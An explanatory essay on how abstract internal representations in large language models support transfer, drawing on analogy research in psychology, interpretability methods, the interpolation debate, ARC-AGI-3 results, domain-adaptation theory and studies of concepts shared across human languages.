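# Abstract internal representations in large models as a basis for transfer

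## What it means for a model to find a new situation familiar

Large AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, convert every input into long lists of numbers and compute their output from those lists. Some patterns in the numbers, called abstract representations, stay largely the same when someone translates the input, swaps the objects in it or replaces a description with a picture, provided that the underlying concept, relation or strategy does not change. These representations can support transfer, the use of what a model learned in one setting to do well in another. If two inputs that look quite different produce the same representation, a response that the model learned for one may carry over to the other. A new situation is "familiar" to a model, in a limited sense that requires no feeling of recognition, when it produces a representation that the model formed on earlier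 inputs and that leads to a response the model already has.

The psychologists Gick and Holyoak encountered the same problem in people. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), they gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet. Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general divides the army into small groups, which converge on the fortress by different roads.

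The fortress and tumour problems have the same strategy, though they have no surface details in common. The strategy is to split the force and let the parts converge on the target. A strategy here means a way of organising steps towards a goal that one can state without naming the objects involved.

Among 50 students who read no story, 8% found the converging-rays solution. In another experiment, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 (92%) solved it. Of the 15 who were not told this, 3 (20%) did, and two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they had not considered the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so poor memory cannot explain the gap. The students knew the solution and could apply it when prompted, but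 most did not connect it to the tumour problem on their own. When Gick and Holyoak removed the two irrelevant stories, 43% solved the problem before any hint and 76% in total, although with groups this small the rise from 20% to 43% was not statistically significant. Bauernschmidt later replicated the advantage of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

The same experiments also produced negative transfer, in which a situation's resemblance to a familiar one prompts a learned response that does not fit. Some students, asked to advise the general themselves, proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of these, 42% later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the other students. Spreading the treatment does not work, because the healthy tissue absorbs the same total dose as the tumour.

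Whether someone spots a shared strategy depends partly on how they encode the problem. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates with one semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average and reproduced them closely on a second attempt. The undergraduates put blocks on inclined planes together and rotating discs together, while the doctoral students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

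Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the governing law varied separately. Two of them differed only in the final question, which changed the law that the solver needed. One novice sorted this set entirely by surface features, and put two momentum problems under energy because their wording mentioned energy. A physics professor differed from the intended grouping on only one problem. A fourth-year student fell in between, grouping the problems by law but then splitting those groups by the objects involved. These samples are small, and eight undergraduates should not be taken to represent all beginners. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, obtained findings from three introductory classes that contrast with the original ones.

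A problem is surface-novel when its wording, symbols, language or medium is new but the solver has met its structure before, as with the tumour problem for someone who knows the fortress story. In a structurally novel problem, the relations or rules that determine the right response are new, so a close match with something familiar can lead the solver to a wrong response.

### How researchers read and change internal codes

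A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them based on the surrounding text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

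Because a single activation rarely means much, researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable property of the input or the planned output. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* describes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and lists earlier work that found such directions for truth, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If h is the vector of activations and v is a feature's direction, scaled to length one, the dot product h·v measures how strongly the feature is present. Since vectors add, h can represent many features at once.

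That economy makes the features hard to pick apart by eye. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. It approximates h as a sum

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of one feature. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild h accurately while keeping almost all of the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given feature and try to put a name to it. A feature that responds to the same concept in English and in Chinese, for instance, is a candidate for an abstract representation. The name remains a human guess, and the approximation leaves part of h out.

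An active feature may also be present in the activations without affecting the output. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. In steering, they add or suppress a feature or vector during the computation, for example by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets how strongly the vector v is added. Activation patching uses two runs of the model, such as one on a prompt asking for the capital of France and another on a prompt asking for the capital of Japan. The researcher copies the activations at a chosen layer and position from the French run into the Japanese one. If the answer changes from Tokyo to Paris, those activations carry the information that determines the answer. If nothing changes, the researcher tries another layer or position.

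Steering results need careful interpretation because a strong push can produce activations that no ordinary input would. The experiment then shows what a direction can do to the output, which may differ from what it does in normal use. Patching copies activations that occurred in an actual run, but inserting them into another run can still create an unnatural combination.

### Retrieval, interpolation and recombination

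Language models may have abstract codes that they can apply to something new, or they may mostly look up and blend what they have already seen. The best-known proponent of the second view is François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning benchmarks. He wrote on 10 February 2024 that language models "work via memorization and interpolation" (quoted in Willison, 2024). On this view, they are useful for known tasks that match their training data.

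In *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet treats a language model as a static store of programs. Each program generalises a little by interpolation, and the model can also move between programs, but the result is still only local generalisation. Fast Company Middle East interviewed him for *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* in March 2026, when his organisation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come without instructions. In that interview, he grants that models have many abstractions and more knowledge than a person, but says they lack the ability to recombine that knowledge on the spot when they meet something unseen. He therefore more or less accepts that models have abstract representations, and the remaining disagreement is about how far those representations generalise.

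Others accept that models interpolate but deny that this limits them much. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argued in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that ordinary networks do interpolate, and that the better ones generalise well because they represent their data in a way that makes interpolation work. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard says in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* that models cannot extrapolate beyond their training distribution, but that the distribution is so large that they can do things which look very creative. On this view, an input can be unlike any training example in its words or pixels while its abstract code still falls between codes the model already has. For example, a tumour problem could be close to a fortress problem in the model's abstract representation space.

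Several results since March bear on this dispute. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score on the benchmark's semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. Their own harness, the software that manages a model's inputs and memory, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. Models using this harness scored about 99% on the public games with no change to their weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compact its history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September, using a standard harness that lets the model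 carry notes forward. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's harness.

Chollet's statement in March that models are "lost" in such games therefore no longer describes the best systems. It is still partly right, because much of the improvement came from setups that let a model build an account of the game step by step and keep it. Chollet had also said in advance that a near-perfect score would not amount to human-level ability. In January 2025, he had acknowledged that passing the much simpler ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some capacity to cope with unfamiliar problems (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such scores cannot show which internal representations a model used, because calculating them doesn't involve looking inside the model.

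Some of the disagreement is about what "interpolate" means. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) measured interpolation using the standard geometric definition, which is based on the convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the points were pins on a board, a rubber band stretched around them would mark its edge. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull, which makes it a weighted average of old points, and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

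In high dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the existing data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the earlier points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is roughly 11 trillion examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

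Training a network does not ensure that its internal representations of new cases fall between those of old ones. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, an image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random and counted how many ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 10 of the numbers, 90% did, but this fell to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. The share also declined exponentially for raw pixels. Since networks like these classify new images well, the researchers concluded that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a network will generalise.

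Bonnasse-Gahot's paper directly answers theirs. If two training points sit at the ends of a curved line, a new point halfway along the curve is between them on the curve but off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull. High-dimensional activations might lie on a simple curve or surface of this sort. To look for one, Bonnasse-Gahot passed the 128 activations of a classifier's last hidden layer through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructed them. Eight numbers in the bottleneck, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that reduced space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

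Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that reducing dimensions can create a false appearance of interpolation. They used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a many-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Every corner of such a cube lies outside the hull of the others, but the drawings suggested a good deal of interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check is a reasonable defence because it establishes that the reduced space keeps what the classifier needs, but it does not establish that the reduction preserved the hull relations. The experiments also used small classifiers of handwritten digits and everyday images, which are very different from language models. Both papers found the hull a poor guide to how well a model performs, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better.

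The term "out-of-distribution" has the same problem. A sentence can be far from the training data in its vocabulary but close to it in its logical form. The term is useful only when the experimenter specifies how the test differs from the training data.

### Four links between a learned response and a new case

For a learned response to reach a new situation through an abstract representation, four things have to hold:

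1. The new input produces a code that the model already uses for familiar cases.
2. That code influences what the model does.
3. The code holds whatever matters for choosing a strategy.
4. The model can carry out the strategy in the new setting.

Gick and Holyoak's students mostly failed at the start of this chain. They remembered the fortress story, but the tumour problem did not bring it to mind until they were given a one-sentence hint. A model could fail in the same way when a problem it can usually solve is phrased unusually. Comparing activations for the two phrasings would reveal the failure, since a code would appear for the usual phrasing but not for the unusual one.

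A model may represent a concept well without using that representation to produce its answer. Steering and patching can test whether the representation affects the answer, because they change the representation and leave the input the same.

A code can carry over to a new situation, drive behaviour and still lead to the wrong answer because it leaves out something that matters. The novice who classified momentum problems as energy problems had a stable category and acted on it, but the category did not include the fact that decides which law applies. Making a code more abstract does not necessarily help, because abstraction discards detail, and that detail may be what separates two cases that need different treatment.

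A solver who has the right strategy must still work out how to carry it out. A general can divide an army by ordering the soldiers to split up, but dividing a strong ray probably means finding several machines that each emit a weak one, and Gick and Holyoak point out that the solver has to supply this step. A model might likewise have the right plan but lack the vocabulary, tools or working memory to execute it.

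A model may succeed on a task that looks unfamiliar because it saw the same case in training or used a shortcut, so success does not prove that all four links are in place. The stronger experiments combine a measurement inside the model, an intervention on what was measured, and a test of behaviour.

### A bound on transfer, and where it gives out

Learning theory has a precise way of separating the similarity of two sets of inputs from the question of whether the same answers suit both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that learns from labelled examples in one domain, the source, and then has to work in another, the target. A domain here is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right label for each. Leaving aside a term that allows for estimating from limited data, their result is

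target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + λ.

The source error is the share of source inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, and the target error is the same share in the target domain. Any two classifiers that the learner could have chosen disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares over all such pairs. It ranges from 0 to 2, and the ½ rescales it to between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier available to the learner achieves. Unlike the divergence, it requires labels to compute. It is small when one classifier works well in both domains.

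The proof compares the learned classifier, h, with that best joint rule, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate differs from their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target.

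The bound applies to internal representations as well as to raw inputs. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper with a slightly looser version of the formula, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues converted every input to a representation before comparing the domains. Their test case was labelling words by part of speech, with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. They estimated the distance between the domains by training a classifier to tell news from biomedicine. If the classifier does little better than chance, the representations of the two domains are close. They tried three representations: the original word features, a random compression of them, and one that described each feature by how often it occurs with features common to both domains.

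| Representation | Training loss on news | Distance between domains (0 to 2) | Labelling error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Co-occurrence with shared features | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random compression brought the domains together by blurring all distinctions, including the one between nouns and verbs. Only the last representation had both a small distance between domains and a low loss on the news text, and it had the lowest error on the biomedical text.

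In an invented example, a classifier working on a model's codes has a source error of 2%, half the divergence is 3% and λ is 1%. The target error is then at most 6%. If λ is instead 40%, because the right response to a code in the target often differs from the right response to the same code in the source, the upper bound rises to 45%. Perfectly matching codes, with a divergence of zero, would lower it only to 42%. The target error must also be at least 38%, because by the definition of λ no available rule has source and target errors that sum to less than 40%, and this classifier's source error is 2%.

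Ben-David and colleagues proved these results for yes-or-no classifiers of limited complexity. A language model that writes paragraphs is much more complicated, and nobody can calculate its error rate from the formula. The separation of terms still applies, though. Comparing activations can provide evidence that two situations share a code, but not evidence about λ, which depends on the right answers in the new situation.

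λ can be large even when the match is good and the source error is low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which the match itself makes λ large. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right label is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 for those below 1½. A rule that answers 1 for anything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either set, so λ is 0 before any matching.

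Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so no test could tell them apart. But a code of 0.75 now represents −0.25 in the source, where the label is 1, and 1.75 in the target, where the label is 0. The labels are reversed like this at practically every point. Any classifier that is right about a code in one domain is therefore wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 100%, and λ has risen from 0 to 1. A classifier with 2% error on the source has 98% error on the target, and further training that lowers the source error raises the target error.

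Zhao and colleagues also proved that a milder form of the problem is unavoidable whenever the mix of right answers differs between domains. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of the source cases and 80% of the target cases. If the codes have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that reads only the codes answers "yes" equally often in both, so its two error rates must sum to at least 30%. At about the same time, Johansson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that discarding information to bring two domains closer can introduce error that can't be observed without target labels. In the shifted-numbers example, someone who checked only the codes and the source error would see that the codes matched perfectly and the classifier was well trained, but not that every answer had reversed in the target.

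## Concepts shared across human languages

Translating a sentence replaces nearly every token but keeps most of its meaning, so comparing translations is a direct way to look for abstract representations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

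To follow the computation, the researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features reproduce what the model computes in their own layer and in later ones. From these features they drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature raises or lowers other features and the final answer. They pruned each graph to its most influential features. A connected group of features that does a particular job is called a circuit, and the three prompts produced very similar ones:

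1. On the word "small", "petit" or "小", features in the early layers respond to the word's connection with size.
2. At the end of the prompt, features in the middle layers respond to the request for an antonym.
3. Together, these activate "say large" features, which promote words for "large" in many languages.
4. In parallel, features that detect the language of the opening quotation mark and of the document direct the output towards the right word in that language.

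The graphs don't show part of the third step. The model's attention heads carry information from one token to another, and the antonym features seem to work by changing which tokens the heads take it from. The method cannot detect effects of that kind, and the researchers give this as a concrete example of its weakness.

The parts of the circuit that the researchers call multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active in all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs, which keep the features that matter a good deal to the answer. The model therefore represents the problem with largely the same features in each language but relies on a somewhat different subset of them to produce the answer.

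The researchers made three edits to test whether the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language are separate parts of the model's computation. To change the operation, they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the original prompt used. To change the operand, they replaced the size features with heat features from an English prompt containing "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language-detecting features changed the language of the answer but not the operation or operand.

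In the first edit, the researchers added the synonym features at six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the answer switched at about four times the ordinary strength. The switching point was similar in all three languages, which supports the idea that the features have the same function in each. But if these features alone made the model produce synonyms, their ordinary strength should have been enough. The synonym and antonym features resemble function vectors (vectors that make a model carry out a task). They have opposite effects on the answer but do not point in opposite directions.

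### Measuring how much two languages share

One word puzzle says little about the rest of a model. For a broader measure, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. They compared the versions by intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = features active in both versions ÷ features active in at least one version

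Suppose an English paragraph activates 60 features, its French translation activates 50, and 30 of these are the same. The union contains 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 features, so the IoU is 30/80, or 0.375. Any two paragraphs would share some features, so the evidence for shared meaning is the difference between this score and the score for an unrelated pair. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 50 features and shares 10 with the English one, their IoU is 10/100, or 0.1.

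In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features near the input and output were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much less so. A smaller Anthropic model had less overlap between languages, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which do not share an alphabet. Anthropic reports in a plain-language summary that the larger model shared more than twice as much between languages as the smaller one.

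That September, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported in *Circuits Updates* that IoU rises as texts get longer. Longer texts might simply collect more stray activations unrelated to meaning, or the model might build up a fuller representation as it reads. To separate these explanations, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences, which are about as long. The last sentences overlapped more. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. If stray activations explained the rise, neither comparison should show a difference, whereas a representation that becomes richer and more specific to its topic should produce both results. The post describes its contents as preliminary, but the check is sensible. Because of the length effect, IoU scores are comparable only for texts of similar length.

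Anthropic's claim that sharing grows with scale rests on two models from one company. Wider comparisons give less consistent results. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined features for toxic language in two of Alibaba's Qwen models and found somewhat stronger and more stable overlap in the model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) than in the one with 1.7 billion. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared grammar circuits in models of several sizes. Similarity between languages rose with size in some model families, but levelled off or barely changed in others. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found three recurring profiles among five models. The shared fraction rose steadily with depth in the Qwen models, whereas it was close to saturation in Google's Gemma.

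More training increases sharing across languages more consistently than more parameters do. Gidi and colleagues also examined versions of the multilingual model BLOOM saved during training, and found that its grammar circuits generally became more alike across languages. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared BLOOM after 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. Between those two points, its score on a grammatical agreement task changed little, but the number of features shared across languages grew substantially.

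A raw count of shared features can exaggerate how much meaning two languages have in common inside a model, because some shared features detect punctuation rather than concepts. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or parentheses. The most consistently shared features in the five-model comparison included markers for sentence-final punctuation and for phrases that introduce an answer. Anthropic's comparison with unrelated paragraphs reduces this problem, since features for full stops would be active there too.

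### Why predicting the next word might merge languages

Language models can use the same internal representation for "small" and "petit" without being explicitly trained to do so. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* that ordinary next-word prediction can produce much of this sharing if languages have a common abstract structure. They tested the idea on invented languages whose structure they knew exactly.

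A sentence in these languages starts as a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, further rules replace each of those with two more, and after four rounds there is a sentence of 16 words. Two languages use the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower levels. To make a translation pair, the researchers generate one upper structure and complete it once in each language. The upper levels represent what a sentence means, and the lower levels represent how each language expresses it.

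Predicting the next word well requires inferring the hidden symbols above it. The best possible method, belief propagation, uses the words so far to estimate the probabilities of higher and higher symbols, then works back down to the next word. For a hierarchy of L levels this takes 2L − 1 steps, or seven for four levels. If a network's layers carry out these steps in order, the early layers deal with one language's words, the middle layers hold the symbols that both languages use, and the last layers return to one language's words. Similarity between translations should then be low at both ends and highest in the middle.

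Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, showed this pattern when trained on the invented languages. Languages with more levels in common had more similar codes. With little training data, the networks learned only the lower rules and showed little similarity, which fits the way sharing grew during BLOOM's training. OLMo-3-7B, an openly released model, showed a similar pattern for English and Polish. The theory also explains why the middle layers never become completely language-neutral, because the model still needs the lower-level information to choose its next word.

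The theory also led to a new prediction. If each layer carries forward old, language-specific information along with newly computed information, removing the old part should make the representations of translations more similar. Doshi and colleagues subtracted from each layer whatever they could predict linearly from the previous layer. In most layers of both Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the remainder was more similar across languages. This is better evidence than a fit to known patterns, although a hierarchy with fixed branching still drastically simplifies human language.

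In the invented-language experiments, two networks developed similar middle layers even when each was trained only on its own language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a comparable result for real languages. As the training text for separate single-language models grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, their representations of matching sentences became steadily more similar, while the similarity for mismatched sentences stayed near zero.

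However, this kind of similarity is not enough for transfer. Two maps of a city can show the same distances between landmarks, but if one map is rotated, coordinates read from it will lead to the wrong place on the other. Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity, in which the same items are near each other in both languages, from alignment, in which a property is encoded along the same directions in both languages. They tested alignment by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, on one language and applying it unchanged to the other.

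Without any mixed-language sentences in training, the probe did not transfer to the other language, however much data the network had. It did transfer once the researchers swapped enough phrases for their equivalents in the other language. The amount of training data needed was inversely proportional to the share of swapped phrases, so cutting that share from 10% to 1% would require about ten times as many sentences. A learned response depends on particular directions in the activations, so it works in a new language only if the two languages' representations are aligned. On this theory, common structure makes the representations similar, and text that mixes languages aligns them so that the same response works in both.

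### Whether models work in English

An alternative explanation for shared codes is that a model translates everything into English internally. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found apparent evidence for this in Llama-2, which Meta trained mostly on English. According to *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026), Wendler and colleagues asked Llama-2 to translate a word between two non-English languages and converted its intermediate activations into words. The resulting words were often the original word's English equivalent.

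The logit lens converts an earlier layer's contents into words by applying the model's final output step to that layer. It can only return words from the model's vocabulary. If the layer holds a code that belongs to no language, the lens still returns the nearest word, which will often be English in a model trained mostly on English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a lens to the middle layers of a model that processes sound. The recordings and prompts were all in English, yet 38.5% of the top words were Chinese and 52.6% were English. A model that simply worked in English should not produce so much Chinese. The idea of music also appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian for the same clip.

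Whether a model appears to use English internally also depends on how this is measured. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first two were the logit lens and a version of it with an adjustment learned for each layer. The third ignored vocabulary and matched activations to the language whose typical activations they most resembled. The plain logit lens detected much more English than the other two, which tended to indicate the language of the task. The English signal was also stronger in Llama-2 than in Apertus, a model with more balanced training data. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so their results cannot establish which method is right, but they do show that detecting English with the plain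 lens alone is weak evidence for an English pivot.

Training models without English is a more direct test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another on equal parts of the other four languages. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most multilingual features at every mixture, and the model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A 4-layer model did not have this pattern, so the separation into stages may need a certain depth.

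English can have advantages even in a model that does not depend on it as a pivot. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Output in other languages depends more on extra features that select both a word and a language. Features for English quotation marks also help the English answer by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it. The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. This fits the three edits, in which the concept moved freely between languages but the last stages of the circuit worked differently for English.

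### Translation, grammar and invented languages

If a model has a common code for meaning, it should be able to translate by converting the source language into that code and then the code into the target language. An intermediate form like this, which belongs to neither language, is called an interlingua. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in three ways.

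They began with what the hypothesis implies about translation quality. A model that goes through an interlingua needs to be good at reading the source and writing the target, but it needs no special skill for each pair of languages. Brinton and colleagues therefore tried to predict scores from the formula

translation score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × (skill in source) + β₂ × (skill in target).

Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, and skill in each language was estimated from multiple-choice questions. For 18 languages, the formula explained 73.9% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's scores and 51.0% in those of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Adding the product of the two skills raised Llama's figure to 74.1% and left Aya's unchanged. Pair-specific effects could take other forms, but a separate analysis leaves little variation for them to explain.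 Giving each language one fixed value as a source and another as a target explained 93.2% of the variation for Llama and 87.9% for Aya.

Brinton and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that most favoured a correct translation. Some heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 translation directions among eight languages. Disabling the ten most helpful heads for a target language lowered BLEU by roughly twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers to questions in a single language, which suggests that translation reuses more general mechanisms. The effect on grammar judgements was smaller, so the heads are not fully general.

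The third experiment is the closest to transfer in practice. The researchers further trained two models on text in Xhosa, a southern African language the models handled poorly. The text was mixed with some English, French and German but included no translations. Llama's score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.81, nearly the 24.88 it reached after training on paired Xhosa and English sentences. A smaller model, TinyAya-3B, gained 73% as much from the unpaired text as from the paired sentences. Learning to read Xhosa was apparently enough to connect the language to a translation ability the models already had. However, their original training may have included translated text, and Brinton and colleagues do not claim that the shared code would have formed without it.

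Grammar is a harder case, because languages differ in which distinctions they mark. Gidi and colleagues studied how verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. Spanish changes the verb for nearly every subject, Swedish does not change it in the present tense, and English mostly adds an "s" after "he" or "she". The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with one subject into a prompt with another, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the matching verb form. This showed which heads mattered for agreement in each language.

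Among languages that conjugate their verbs, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean an identical pattern and 0 no relation. The maps for languages that do not conjugate were much less similar to these. English fell in between. In all six models, its map was closer to those of conjugating languages for forms such as "he speaks" than for forms such as "I speak". What two languages share therefore depends on whether they require the same operation at that moment. The tests used artificial prompts and only cases that the models got right, so they provide little evidence about errors or ordinary prose.

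Invented languages are a stronger test, because a model cannot have been trained on any text in them. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of fictional languages in ordinary English and asked models to use them, without giving sample output. The rules combined rare features with some that no known language has, so following familiar word patterns would often give the wrong answer. The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama without instruction training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one of these set-ups, and most set-ups followed most of the rules. Some outputs matched complicated answer keys exactly.

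Performance was uneven, and the researchers did not look inside the models. The results rule out a simple account in which output depends only on which words usually occur together, but they do not show that the models used the same internal representations as for real languages. The task also helps the model a great deal by describing the new language's rules in English, so the model can use familiar concepts to interpret them.

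### When facts fail to cross

A model can represent "small" the same way across languages and still be unable to answer in Persian a question it answers correctly in English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by continuing a model's training on Persian text after removing everything about the people and things the questions were about. Any correct answer in Persian then had to come from English knowledge or from guessing. When choosing among difficult answer options, the model answered correctly in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of the facts it did not. Guessing and easier questions therefore account for a good part of its success, and only a minority of its English knowledge transferred.

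Larger models do not reliably remove gaps between languages. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models transfer knowledge between languages better than smaller ones, with diminishing returns. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) measured how well AI agents carry out tasks in eleven languages. English had the best results at every size of Qwen 3.5. Performance in the other ten languages also improved with size, but English's lead over their average grew from 8.1 percentage points in the 35-billion-parameter model to 12.7 in the 397-billion-parameter one. Agent tasks can fail for many reasons besides missing facts, so this gap does not measure how much the languages share internal representations.

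In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained many tiny models from scratch to find out what determines whether a model can recall a fact in one language after learning it in another. The training data gave the years and cities in which invented people were born and died. The two languages were sets of sentence templates with no words in common, but names, cities and years were written identically in both. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers then tested recall of the one-language facts, using a new template in the same language and then the other language. Recall was always above 99% in the same language but ranged from 40% to 100% in the other.

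The difference appeared early in training. In models that went on to transfer well, sentences stating the same kind of fact with the same answer had similar activations in both languages. In those that transferred poorly, there was a phase when activations grouped by language instead. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score:

unification = similarity of a fact's codes across languages ÷ similarity of its codes within one language

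The score is the average similarity across languages divided by the average similarity within one language, so averages of 0.72 and 0.90 give a score of 0.8. A score near 1 means that changing a sentence's language alters the model's internal representation no more than rewording the sentence does. Over many training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy across languages. It was also about as good as a small cross-language test set for choosing which model to keep.

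One of two properties of the data that made the codes separate is how well the language of a text predicts the answer. If Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, a model can improve its guesses by detecting Spanish, before it has learned any individual fact. The researchers added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset, placing them so that every answer was equally common in both languages in one copy and so that the existing imbalance grew in the other. Cross-language recall was consistently worse with the unbalanced copy.

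Transfer also depends on how easily the model can tell the languages apart. When models read text one character at a time instead of one word at a time, they took longer to identify the language, and transfer improved. Putting one language in capitals made it easy to identify again, and transfer got worse, although the facts and sentences had not changed. Adding more sentence templates also improved transfer, but training ten times longer or on ten times as many facts did not.

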